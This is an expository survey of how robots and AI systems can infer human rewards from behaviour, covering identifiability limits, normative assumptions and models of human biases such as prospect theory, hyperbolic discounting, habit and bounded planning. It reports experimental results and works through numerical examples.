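Perhaps a computer could learn how people plan from data instead of using a designer's guess. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student presumably didn't want to lose sleep over a paper that would be late. A noisy rationality model treats the lateness as random error, so it can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and meant to finish even later.

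The theorem rules out learning both parts without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough on its own, because a person who plans backwards could do so everywhere. They therefore added a second assumption, either that the computer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their demonstrators were programs that moved around small grids containing walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. One planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve demonstrators in all. A neural network learned to turn rewards into moves as the demonstrator did. The computer then adjusted its estimate of the reward until the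 network's moves matched the demonstrator's. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner in order to apply the assumption that people are close to optimal.

They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by following it. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

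| How the computer modelled planning | True reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| The same, without that starting point | 3% | 72% |

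The method in the last row did not assume that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It predicted moves better than any other method but recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrator wanted. The same happened with the biased demonstrators.

Learning the planner improved the inferred rewards, but much of the gain seems to have come from detecting noise rather than biases. A method given only the information about which demonstrators were noisy, which assumed noisily rational planning for them and perfect planning for the rest, would have averaged about 86 per cent on the same figures. That equals the method that learned the planner and rewards together, but is lower than the method that learned from known rewards.

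Shah and colleagues emphasise another drawback, the neural network's inaccuracy. With an exact planner instead, the computer earned 98 per cent for the perfect demonstrator, compared with about 87 per cent with the learned planners. The researchers conclude that this inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. For two of the noisy demonstrators, the exact planner earned less than 10 per cent, and its overall average was 72 per cent.

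*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the idea of known rewards further and trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without describing the planner. The training requires tasks in which someone already knows what the person wants. Experimenters can create these by telling people what to aim for, but people do not always adopt the aim. For example, if a model had been trained on the assumption that the uncooperative players in the Overcooked study wanted to make soup, it would have learned to treat their behaviour as a lack of skill.

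### What has to come from outside the data

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, argues in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that observation alone can't establish what counts as a reward. Suppose a pattern of firing neurons reliably predicts what someone will do next. The firing might be the anticipation of ice cream, and so part of a goal, or it might trigger a tic that the person dislikes and can't stop. Observation can show what the firing causes, but whether it counts as a reward is, in his words, "fundamentally kind of arbitrary" unless someone adds a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also use the term "normative assumptions", for assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see their result as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies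 how they ought to be.

"Arbitrary" overstates it a little. Most people would separate the craving from the tic by asking the person, who would be glad to lose the tic. That is sensible, but it gives the person's own view of their behaviour a special authority that did not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone.

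If that is right, a reward model can't avoid normative assumptions. Its defenders can still argue that these assumptions are modest and give the model real content. They have four main ways to restrict the model.

### Fewer features and more situations

Roboticists usually restrict which functions of state and action can serve as rewards. In the kitchen, they might let the reward depend only on walking time and on brushing past the robot. This rules out a reward of 1 for whatever the person did, and some behaviour no longer fits any allowed reward. For example, all three of the earlier trips across the kitchen can be optimal only if both penalties are zero, and the modeller can forbid that.

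The restriction works only if the features are things a person might plausibly care about. A feature for "does what she did last Tuesday" would again let a reward fit whatever she did. The designer's choice of features therefore reflects a view of what people care about, and if the list omits something important, no amount of data will reveal its weight. Hadfield-Menell blames missing features for many failures of AI systems, such as platforms that measure how much people use them but not how much they regret it. Some values are also hard to turn into features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that to judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do.

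A reward model with many features can still be informative. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, which Google Maps researchers estimated from 110 million trips. A model that size could memorise a great deal, but we can still learn about travellers from it if its parameters stay fixed while it predicts new trips.

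The second restriction is to require one reward to explain a person's behaviour in several environments. Even if a person is exactly noisily rational, watching them in a single environment leaves the reward partly open. Suppose we add 3 points to a person's reward for each step on to the kitchen rug and take off 3 for each step off it. Every trip that starts and ends on bare floor has the same total as before, so the person behaves in the same way. The general form of this change is

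R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where Φ gives any number to each state, E[Φ(s′)] is its average value in the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result for a standard noisy model of choice: behaviour determines the reward only up to a change of this form.

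This does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for a noisily rational person, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order in that environment. But if someone puts a chair on the rug, so that trips can end there, the extra 3 points matter. Skalse and Abate show that if the effects of actions change in even one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can rank policies as differently as any two rewards could.

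Watching the person in the changed environment can remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that two environments that differ in the right way are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) finds that if the observer can choose the environments freely, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. But *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with a single task leaves the ambiguity in place, even though the person is trying to teach.

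These theorems are useful, but they all assume that the observer already knows how the person gets from reward to action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proves a similar result for several people who share a reward, acknowledges that real humans do not follow its idealised model. Observing behaviour in more environments cannot rule out a reversal of signs, because the coffee lover and the backwards coffee hater behave alike in all of them.

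Testing a reward model in several environments can show that it is wrong. Economists depend on this when they predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car owners wanted under the high tax, then computed what they would do under a lower tax with more expensive petrol. A record of their habits under the old tax would not give this forecast. Because the forecast could turn out false, the reward model makes a substantive claim.

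### Asking people and trusting their competence

People can also say what they want. Someone who takes the long way round a robot can explain that the floor looked wet, which the robot might never have learned by watching. In principle the theorem still applies, because speaking is an action too. A planner that reverses everything would also reverse speech, so the backwards coffee hater would say "I love coffee". To use what people say as evidence, a robot has to assume that they mostly mean it and mostly know what they want. This is usually a good assumption, but it is more doubtful for the biscuit eater who says they are giving up biscuits and still eats them every evening.

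Observing the person's reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell which explanation is right. With a human Alice, they would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. It would be easier to watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand.

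The remaining restriction is to assume that people are roughly competent, so that what they do tends to bring about what they want. For noisy rationality, this means that β is positive, which excludes the backwards coffee hater. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues recovered 86 per cent of the reward with this assumption and 3 per cent without it. Hadfield-Menell calls it "not a crazy assumption about people", and it is hard to disagree, because we could hardly treat someone as having purposes if we thought that everything they did worked against them.

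But the assumption that people are better at getting what they want than someone acting at random is too weak to settle many of the cases that matter to a helpful robot. A person who eats a biscuit every evening may want the biscuits, or may be a competent person with one lapse, and the assumption fits both. If we assume instead that people succeed at nearly everything, the robot will conclude that the graduate student wanted to miss the deadline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that resource rationality, which treats many errors as sensible uses of limited thinking, can supply a standard between these extremes.

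### Behaviour that would refute the model

With these restrictions, the model amounts to a definite claim that a person's choices, over a stated range of situations, follow from one fixed set of weights on features named in advance and one fixed human model. That human model assigns higher probability to better options.

That claim can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a robot watches someone choose between tea and coffee, and they choose coffee 88 per cent of the time when both are within reach and 73 per cent when the coffee is a short walk away. With β = 1, this means coffee has a utility 2 higher than tea, and the walk has a utility of −1. If each metre lowers the utility by the same amount, the model predicts that they will choose coffee 27 per cent of the time when the walk is three times as long. If they still choose it 73 per cent of the time, perhaps out of habit, the model is wrong.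 Noisy rationality also implies that putting juice beside the tea won't change the odds between tea and coffee, since those odds depend only on the utilities of the two. If a person switches from mostly coffee to mostly tea when juice appears, the model is wrong whatever utilities they assign to the drinks.

A modeller can always add a feature when a reward fails to predict someone's behaviour. Erna, the polite dinner guest, takes an apple only if it isn't the last piece of fruit. A penalty for emptying the bowl explains this, though no fixed ranking of fruit does. Adding the penalty is legitimate if it leads to new predictions, for example that Erna will also decline the last orange but will take the last apple when she is alone at home. If the modeller needs another feature for each of those cases, the reward is again just a copy of her behaviour.

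Passing such tests would show that the model predicts people, which is an achievement, but not that people are agents. A reward model of the thermostat, with a single feature and a fixed weight, passes too. Behavioural tests also cannot support the assumption that β is positive, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every prediction unchanged.

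## Can human error be built into the model?

Noisy rationality can account for someone who usually takes the better route around a kitchen robot but occasionally takes the worse one, by treating the worse choices as random errors. Random errors don't favor any particular direction, so they matter less as the robot observes more trips. But people also make mistakes that go in the same direction every time, and those don't average out.

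The formula can't represent such mistakes. If a person has two options that differ in utility by d, the probability that they choose the better one is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)),

which is never below one half unless β is negative. If most people pick the worse option, the best the model can do is set β to 0 and predict a coin toss, as Kwon, Biyik and colleagues point out in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020). A robot that doesn't know the utilities has a different problem, because it will take whatever people choose most often for what they prefer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

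Several research groups have tried to build systematic errors into the human model while leaving the reward function alone. They have concentrated on these departures from rationality:

| Departure | What the person does | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Chooses what is best now and ignores what comes next | Takes a mug from a robot by the handle, then has to change grip to put it on a shelf |
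| Distorted probabilities | Gives unlikely outcomes too much weight and likely ones too little | Brakes at a yellow light that almost never turns red in time, and surprises the robot car waiting to turn |
| Loss aversion | Minds a loss more than they welcome an equal gain | Refuses a robot's faster assembly routine because it occasionally jams |
| False beliefs | Acts sensibly on a wrong picture of the world | Steers a robot arm as if it stopped dead on releasing the stick |
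| Time-inconsistency | Makes a plan and drops it when the moment comes | Books a six o'clock session with an exercise robot, then sends it away at six |
| Habit | Repeats a choice because they made it before | Always passes the robot on the left, although the right is shorter |

### A mug and a shelf

Dragan describes a study of short-sightedness in which people took an object from a robot arm and put it down somewhere else. The robot and the person had the same reward, which was a penalty for awkward positions of the person's arm. A perfect planner would choose a grip that was comfortable both at the handover and at the destination. The robot assumed instead that people think only about the handover:

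u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises r(x, u_R, u_H).

Here u_R is how the robot holds out the object, u_H is how the person grips it, and r is the reward at that moment only. The robot chose the u_R that would give the highest total reward, including the reward for the destination, given that the person would respond in this short-sighted way.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that holding a mug by the handle takes 1 unit of effort at the handover and 9 at the shelf, where the person has to twist their wrist. Holding it by the body takes 3 and then 2. A short-sighted person considers only the handover and takes the handle, for a total of 10 units instead of 5. If the robot's gripper covers the handle, the person takes the mug by the body and uses 5 units, without thinking about the shelf. In the study, the robot did shift people towards better grips.

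In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues question a plausible, hand-written formula for what people find comfortable ("how do we know this cost is any good?") and have the robot learn one from each person's grips instead. Their cost is the squared distance of the arm from a neutral position, with a separate weight for each joint. They assume that people choose among the available grips with noisy rationality, meaning that they are more likely to choose a grip with a lower cost but don't always do so. The robot can learn faster by holding objects out in ways that force an informative choice, though this makes the handovers slightly less comfortable.

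This learned cost function scores a grip only by how it feels at the handover. If someone takes the mug by the body because they are already thinking about the shelf, the robot will infer that they find that grip comfortable. The robot needs to know either how far ahead a person plans or which grips they find comfortable before it can infer the other from their grips.

### Yellow lights and unstable towers

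To model people under risk, Kwon and colleagues took over cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before the person chooses. A reward R becomes

v(R) = Rᵃ if R is a gain, and −λ(−R)ᵇ if R is a loss.

Exponents below 1 shrink the differences between large amounts, and a λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. If the assembly routine that occasionally jams saves ten minutes on nine days out of ten and loses fifty on the tenth, it saves an average of four minutes a day. If losses count double and the exponents are 1, it feels like losing an average of one minute a day.

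A probability p becomes

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c),

with one value of c for gains and another for losses. If c is 0.69, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 11 per cent. Suppose a driver at a yellow light faces a $500 ticket if the light turns red, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and a $40 late fee if they stop. Accelerating costs $25 on average, so it is the better choice. At 11 per cent it would seem to cost about $56, so the driver stops. The model finally applies noisy rationality to the altered values, so people can still slip.

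Kwon and colleagues put much the same choice to 30 people online, who imagined that they were returning a rental car. The researchers varied how much the participants knew about the odds, whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide, and whether the light turned red 95 or 5 per cent of the time. Most participants stopped in every condition, even when accelerating was better on average. When one option was far better than the other, they chose it 93 per cent of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their choices. Noisy rationality and prospect theory fitted the answers equally well when a red light was likely, but prospect theory fitted them much better when it was unlikely.

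They then had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. Of 50 people asked online, 84 per cent chose the stable tower. The researchers measured the gap between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −8.7. Noisy rationality scored −1.3, slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have scored about −1.4.

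Ten people also worked with the real arm. The robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted that they would build the unstable tower, and it kept reaching for the cup they wanted. People finished sooner with the robot that used prospect theory, and the arm travelled less far, although the result for distance was borderline.

The −8.7 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored the model on the same choices they had fitted it to, and a model with this many adjustable numbers can easily match one percentage. With the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (a = 0.88 and c = 0.61 for gains), the unstable tower scores 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory predicts the wrong tower. If a is 0.7 instead, the scores are 6.8 and 8.1, and the theory predicts the right one.

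It is also doubtful that the people who built the stable tower made a mistake. They were "suboptimal" only in the sense that they didn't maximise their average score, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require utility to be proportional to points. If someone's utility is the square root of their points, the stable tower has an expected utility of 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0, so they are right to build the stable one.

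A later version of *When Humans Aren't Optimal* partly answers both worries. Seventeen people played two maze games, and the researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and tested them on the other. Prospect theory still predicted better. Twelve of the 17 chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, a bad gamble on average. But 15 turned down a good gamble to avoid a 5 per cent chance of a large loss. A single curve like the square root can't explain both choices, but giving too much weight to small probabilities can.

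### Pilots with the wrong physics

Someone with a false belief may be planning perfectly well for the world as they believe it to be. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. People are bad at it, partly because they tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

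Suppose a pilot wants to move a craft ten metres to the right. They think the craft moves five metres with each engine burst and then stops, so they fire twice. But the craft keeps drifting and ends up thirty metres away. A computer that assumes the pilot knows the physics will infer that they wanted to go thirty metres.

Reddy and colleagues keep noisy rationality but apply it to the outcomes the pilot expects. The probability of an action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

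Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state s′, and γ discounts the future. Inverse reinforcement learning normally takes the average E over what really happens next, but here the average is over what the person believes will happen next.

The method first uses a person's actions on tasks with known goals to infer the beliefs about physics that best explain those actions. It can then use those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. In the game Lunar Lander, the computer infers where the pilot thinks each command will take the craft and fires the engines that will actually take it there. Twelve people played with and without this help. The inferred physics explained their actions better than the true physics did, and made it possible to assist them. In simulations, the method also recovered the right reward from demonstrations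 based on mistaken beliefs, which a standard method could not do because it assumed the beliefs were correct.

A belief-based model would also suit the distracted drivers in Sadigh's experiment better than a lower weight on avoiding collisions did.

However, Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that many different beliefs usually explain the same actions equally well. If the computer has observed only one task, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal can explain everything the person does. They therefore use several tasks and assume that the person's beliefs about physics are not too far from the truth. In principle, their method can also learn beliefs when the goals are unknown, but they found this too difficult in practice.

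### Donuts on the way to the vegetarian cafe

Almost everyone would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but many of the same people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, the $110 is worth $3.44 now and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $110 is worth $55 and the $100 is worth its full value, so the person takes the $100.

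*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for each step of delay, never leads to such reversals. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes a simpler alternative, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds one fixed penalty for everything that isn't immediate. Economists often use it to study procrastination and abandoned projects.

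People with the same discount curve can plan differently, depending on whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Suppose a vegetarian cafe is worth 15 to Alice and a donut shop is worth 10. The cafe is ten minutes away, and the shop is eight minutes away on the same road. With k = 1 and delays in minutes, the cafe is worth 15/11 = 1.36 at the start and the donuts 10/9 = 1.11, so Alice sets off for the cafe. One minute from the shop, the donuts are worth 5 and the cafe 3.75, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would go in too. If she can reach the cafe by a twelve-minute detour that avoids the shop, it is worth 15/13 = 1.15 at the start, still more than the donuts, so she takes the detour. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive and Beth sophisticated.

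Their version adds a second, identical donut shop closer to where Alice starts. Her trip is therefore a poor choice whether she prefers salad or donuts, because if she prefers donuts she should have gone to the nearer shop. The gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* has the same structure. Going home is worth 0, buying a membership and using it is worth 1, and buying one and then going home is worth −1. Someone who changes their mind after paying gets the worst outcome. These cases are better evidence of error than the stable tower is, because no plausible preference explains the whole trip.

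Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer a person's utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting, naivety or sophistication, and noise. In one test, a person chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. Without time-inconsistency in its model, the program would have inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise.

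A probability of 0.59 is not much to act on, and allowing for ignorance adds more possible explanations for the same behavior. If Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that is closed today, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may be heading to the shop without knowing it is closed.

To check whether the program's explanations were reasonable, Evans and colleagues showed the two trips to 120 people, who had already seen the walker go straight to the cafe on other days. They rated giving in to temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's trip, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. Like Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, this study shows only how observers explain behaviour.

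The model also treats Alice's utilities before discounting as what she really wants, so it puts her preference when she set out above her preference at the shop door. A robot that hides its owner's biscuits relies on the same judgement. Most people would probably agree with it, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an artificial adviser could benefit people by correcting such inconsistencies. But Alice's walk doesn't show which preference should take priority.

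### The same way to work every day

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A for four days. A robot that models the person as noisily rational, and already knows that they only want to get to work quickly, treats the four days as unrelated mistakes. On the fifth morning, it predicts route B as confidently as on the first.

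Laidlaw and Dragan's repair is a small change to the formula. Noisy rationality assigns probabilities to single courses of action. They assign them to whole policies:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy π earns on average. The person in effect chooses a way of behaving once and then sticks to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, and each observed action is evidence about which policy the person has.

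Suppose the robot considers just three policies: always take B (60 per cent likely), always take A (20 per cent), and toss a coin each morning (20 per cent). Four days of A rule out "always B". A coin-tosser would have only a one in sixteen chance of choosing A four times running, so the probability of "always A" rises to 94 per cent. The robot then predicts route A for the fifth day with 97 per cent confidence.

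Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked together, using three of the kitchens. They gave their model the game's reward and no recordings of people playing, though they chose a setting for how consistent players are to suit the data. The model updated its predictions during each game, which lasted about three minutes. It predicted players' actions almost as well as a network trained to copy people from other recordings, while noisy rationality did no better than random guessing.

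Some of that last result comes from players standing still, as they do most of the time. When those moments are excluded, noisy rationality does better but still trails the other two models. Robot cooks trained with the new model also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with noisy rationality. Letting the robot remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though adapting to the partner was a main aim. The researchers suspect that robots with this memory are harder to train.

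Everyone in Overcooked wants to serve soup, so the robot never had to infer the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain people's behaviour when their reward is known can't infer an unknown reward. That seems right, and allowing for habit changes the inference a great deal. Suppose the robot doesn't know which route the walker prefers, and people take their preferred route 80 per cent of the time. If the four mornings are separate choices, each multiplies the odds that the walker prefers A by four, and the robot should be 99.6 per cent sure. If the walker chose once and then stuck to it, the four mornings count as one choice, and the robot should be only 80 per cent sure.

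### Errors as good use of a limited mind

So far each kind of error has needed its own repair. Resource rationality offers a common source for many of them. A person has limited time, memory, attention and knowledge, and does about as well as those limits allow. In one common form, the person uses the way of deciding, m, that maximises

(average utility of the outcome when deciding by m) − (cost of deciding by m).

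Habit saves the effort of planning the same walk every morning. A rough idea of physics is quicker to use than an exact one, and looking one step ahead takes less thought than looking ten steps ahead. It is less obvious what a person saves by discounting hyperbolically or by weighing losses twice as heavily as gains.

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and other co-authors proposed inferring people's goals by assuming that they stop planning early. A planner of this kind works as follows:

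1. It searches forward from the present situation, but only up to a limit.
2. If the search reaches the goal, the person follows the plan it found.
3. If not, the person follows the partial plan that ends closest to the goal.
4. When that plan runs out or something unexpected happens, the planner searches again.

Suppose an office robot is watching someone in a corridor. The person may want a parcel from the storeroom at the right-hand end, or a page from the printer beside the storeroom door. The door is locked, and the key is in the kitchen at the left-hand end. The robot assigns the two goals equal probability. The person then walks right, towards the door, without the key.

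A robot that assumes people plan fully but slip 5 per cent of the time infers that someone who wanted the parcel would most likely have gone left first. The probability that this person wants the parcel therefore falls to 5 per cent. Suppose the robot instead assumes that people search only four steps ahead half the time. A four-step search doesn't reach the lock, and the closest it gets to the parcel is the spot by the door, so the person walks right. Averaged over long and short searches, someone who wants the parcel walks right 50 per cent of the time, so the probability that this person wants it falls only to 34 per cent.

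The person then tries the door, turns round and heads for the kitchen. Someone who wants the parcel would do this 95 per cent of the time, and someone who wants a page 5 per cent. The robot that allows for short searches now assigns the parcel a probability of 91 per cent and can fetch the key, while the robot that assumes full planning assigns it 50 per cent because it still counts the walk to the door as evidence against the parcel.

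Memory is another limit. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, describe someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several apparently irrelevant places. The search makes sense given what the person remembers, but their memory is wrong. In the paper's model, a forgetting process alters the person's record of what they have seen and done. The person then reasons correctly from the altered record and acts on their conclusions. Because old memories can change, the person's beliefs about the past can change even when nothing new has happened.

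An assistant that sees only a person's actions has to estimate both how forgetful the person is and what they currently remember. Zhu and colleagues' program keeps a set of guesses about how forgetful the person is and, for each one, a set of guesses about what they remember. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. In a simulated maze where the walker had to remember an object to know which way to turn, the program found the walker's true forgetfulness in fewer than 100 steps. It could then decide whether a hint would be enough or the walker needed to be told where to go. But the program was given the maze, the goal and the form of the forgetting in advance, and no real person took part.

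People also differ in how deeply they reason about the robot's decisions. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) consider tasks in which a person and a robot steer the same machine at once. At the lowest level of reasoning, the person steers as if the robot weren't there. The researchers compute the robot's best response to that, then the person's best response to that robot, and so on up to a fixed level.

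During the task, the robot compares how the machine moves with how it would have moved under each level, giving more weight to recent moments. It then responds based on the probabilities of all the levels. In simulations, this gave the robot a lower running cost than picking the most likely level or averaging the stored responses. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues say that the method can't identify behaviour outside the set of levels computed beforehand.

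### Does the reward survive?

In all these repairs, the person still has a reward function, and only the route from reward to action changes. Alice and Beth have the same tastes, and the pilot who overshoots wants to land between the same flags as an expert. On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Anca Dragan*, Dragan suggests giving people the benefit of the doubt. They may be acting sensibly under assumptions and constraints that the robot hasn't understood, and the robot's job is to find out what those are. This view is attractive partly because it is how considerate people treat each other. There is also some evidence that it helps predict people, mainly from the second maze in the tests of prospect theory and the recordings from Overcooked.

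Critics can reply that if defenders may add a bias whenever the model fails, they will never have to give the model up. Reddy and colleagues found that, with a single task, beliefs alone can explain any behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, we can't tell biases from wants by observing behaviour. Resource rationality has the same problem, because it can count someone who walks into the same wall all day as rational by assuming that their memory lasts one second.

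Adding a bias to the model, like adding a feature to the reward, is worthwhile only if it helps predict new behaviour, and few of these studies tested that. The maze games tested this with 17 people, but the memory and shared-control studies had no human participants.

The complaint that no list of biases is ever complete is harder to answer. A robot that allows only for short-sightedness will misread someone who is forgetful, and one that allows only for those two will misread someone who is in a hurry. Biases also combine, so six of them, each present or absent, give 64 kinds of person, even ignoring differences in how strong each bias is. Kwon and colleagues warn that even the few extra parameters of prospect theory can lead a robot to overfit when it has little data.

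Laidlaw and Dragan's model largely avoids the list. It allows for any consistent departure from the best policy that doesn't lose too much reward, without representing the cause. This makes it good at predicting behavior, but a robot meant to help often needs to know the cause. If a person takes route A every morning, the model predicts route A for tomorrow whatever the reason. The person may wrongly believe that A is the shortest route, and would be glad to hear about route B. They may know about B but not think the few minutes saved are worth the trouble of changing. Or they may like the trees on route A, in which case the robot had the wrong reward from the start.

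## How badly does a wrong model of people distort the reward a robot learns?

Out of habit, a coffee lover takes the tea within reach one morning instead of walking across the kitchen for coffee. With the utilities from the earlier example, a robot that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 then assigns a 78 per cent probability to this person preferring tea. A robot that assumes β = 10 assigns more than 99.99 per cent, because its model gives a coffee lover only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of taking the nearer tea on any given morning.

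Both robots are wrong, but the one that assumes β = 1 still has some doubt and might ask. If the person fetches coffee the next day, the robot that assumes β = 10 goes from nearly certain about tea to nearly certain about coffee.

### The cost of a wrong β

Researchers often set β to 1 because they have no better estimate. The effect of this choice depends on the scale of the rewards, since scoring the same preferences out of 20 instead of 2 is equivalent to making β ten times larger.

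In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. Simulated people moved around small grids with coloured squares, and a robot had to work out which of 1,000 candidate rewards best described how much a person valued each colour. It learned from five demonstrations, five comparisons between two routes, or five presses of a stop button. One version of the robot assumed that the person's rationality level, β, was 1. Another first estimated β by giving the person four known rewards to pursue and collecting five pieces of feedback on each. When people were very inconsistent, the robot that estimated β did much better than the one that assumed 1, and about as well as a robot that knew the true β.

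Assuming too high a β did more damage than assuming too low a one. If a person's choice is worse than their best option by an amount L, then

P(choice | true reward, β) ≤ exp(−β × L).

The coffee lover loses 1 by taking the tea. At β = 1, the true hypothesis, that the person prefers coffee, gives that choice a probability of at most 0.37. At β = 10 the limit is 0.00005, so the robot almost rules out the true hypothesis after one lapse. At β = 0.1 the robot would be only 55 per cent sure that the person prefers tea. It would also learn slowly from someone who does prefer tea, but it would still favour the correct hypothesis.

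Ghosal and colleagues go further, claiming that if a person never errs, their true reward is among those that fit best, whatever β the robot assumes. This is too strong. Suppose a person values tea over coffee by 1 and always chooses tea. A reward that puts the gap at 3 makes that choice more likely, so a robot free to pick either reward would overestimate the gap. It would still rank the drinks correctly, so the practical advice to err toward a low β mostly holds.

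The exception is a robot that chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were consistent, and comparisons were when people were inconsistent, which qualifies Jeon and colleagues' advice to start with demonstrations. If people answer comparisons very reliably but the robot assumes they don't, it will ask for too few comparisons.

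In simulations of people with systematic biases, estimating β helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimists. Even where it helped, the robot often did far worse than one that knew the bias. In one case the formula fitted an extremely short-sighted person's behaviour almost perfectly, but nearly every candidate reward fitted equally well, so the robot could learn almost nothing about what the person wanted.

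Seven people aged 21 to 58 gave demonstrations and comparisons for five assigned rewards. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by having the controls slip. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, and the method requires telling people which reward to pursue while the robot estimates β.

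### Biases that reveal what people want

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational people are often easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. In one of their simulations, a driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. Among drivers who looked only three or five steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake and ran off the road, while the rest merged.

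The robot had four candidate rewards. It typically gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent after watching the far-sighted driver, no better than a guess, and 50 per cent after watching the driver who looked three steps ahead.

The same thing happened in twenty randomly generated decision problems. Every bias that Chan and colleagues simulated, except a distortion of gains and losses based on prospect theory, made people's behaviour reveal more about their reward than perfectly rational behaviour did for at least one strength of the bias.

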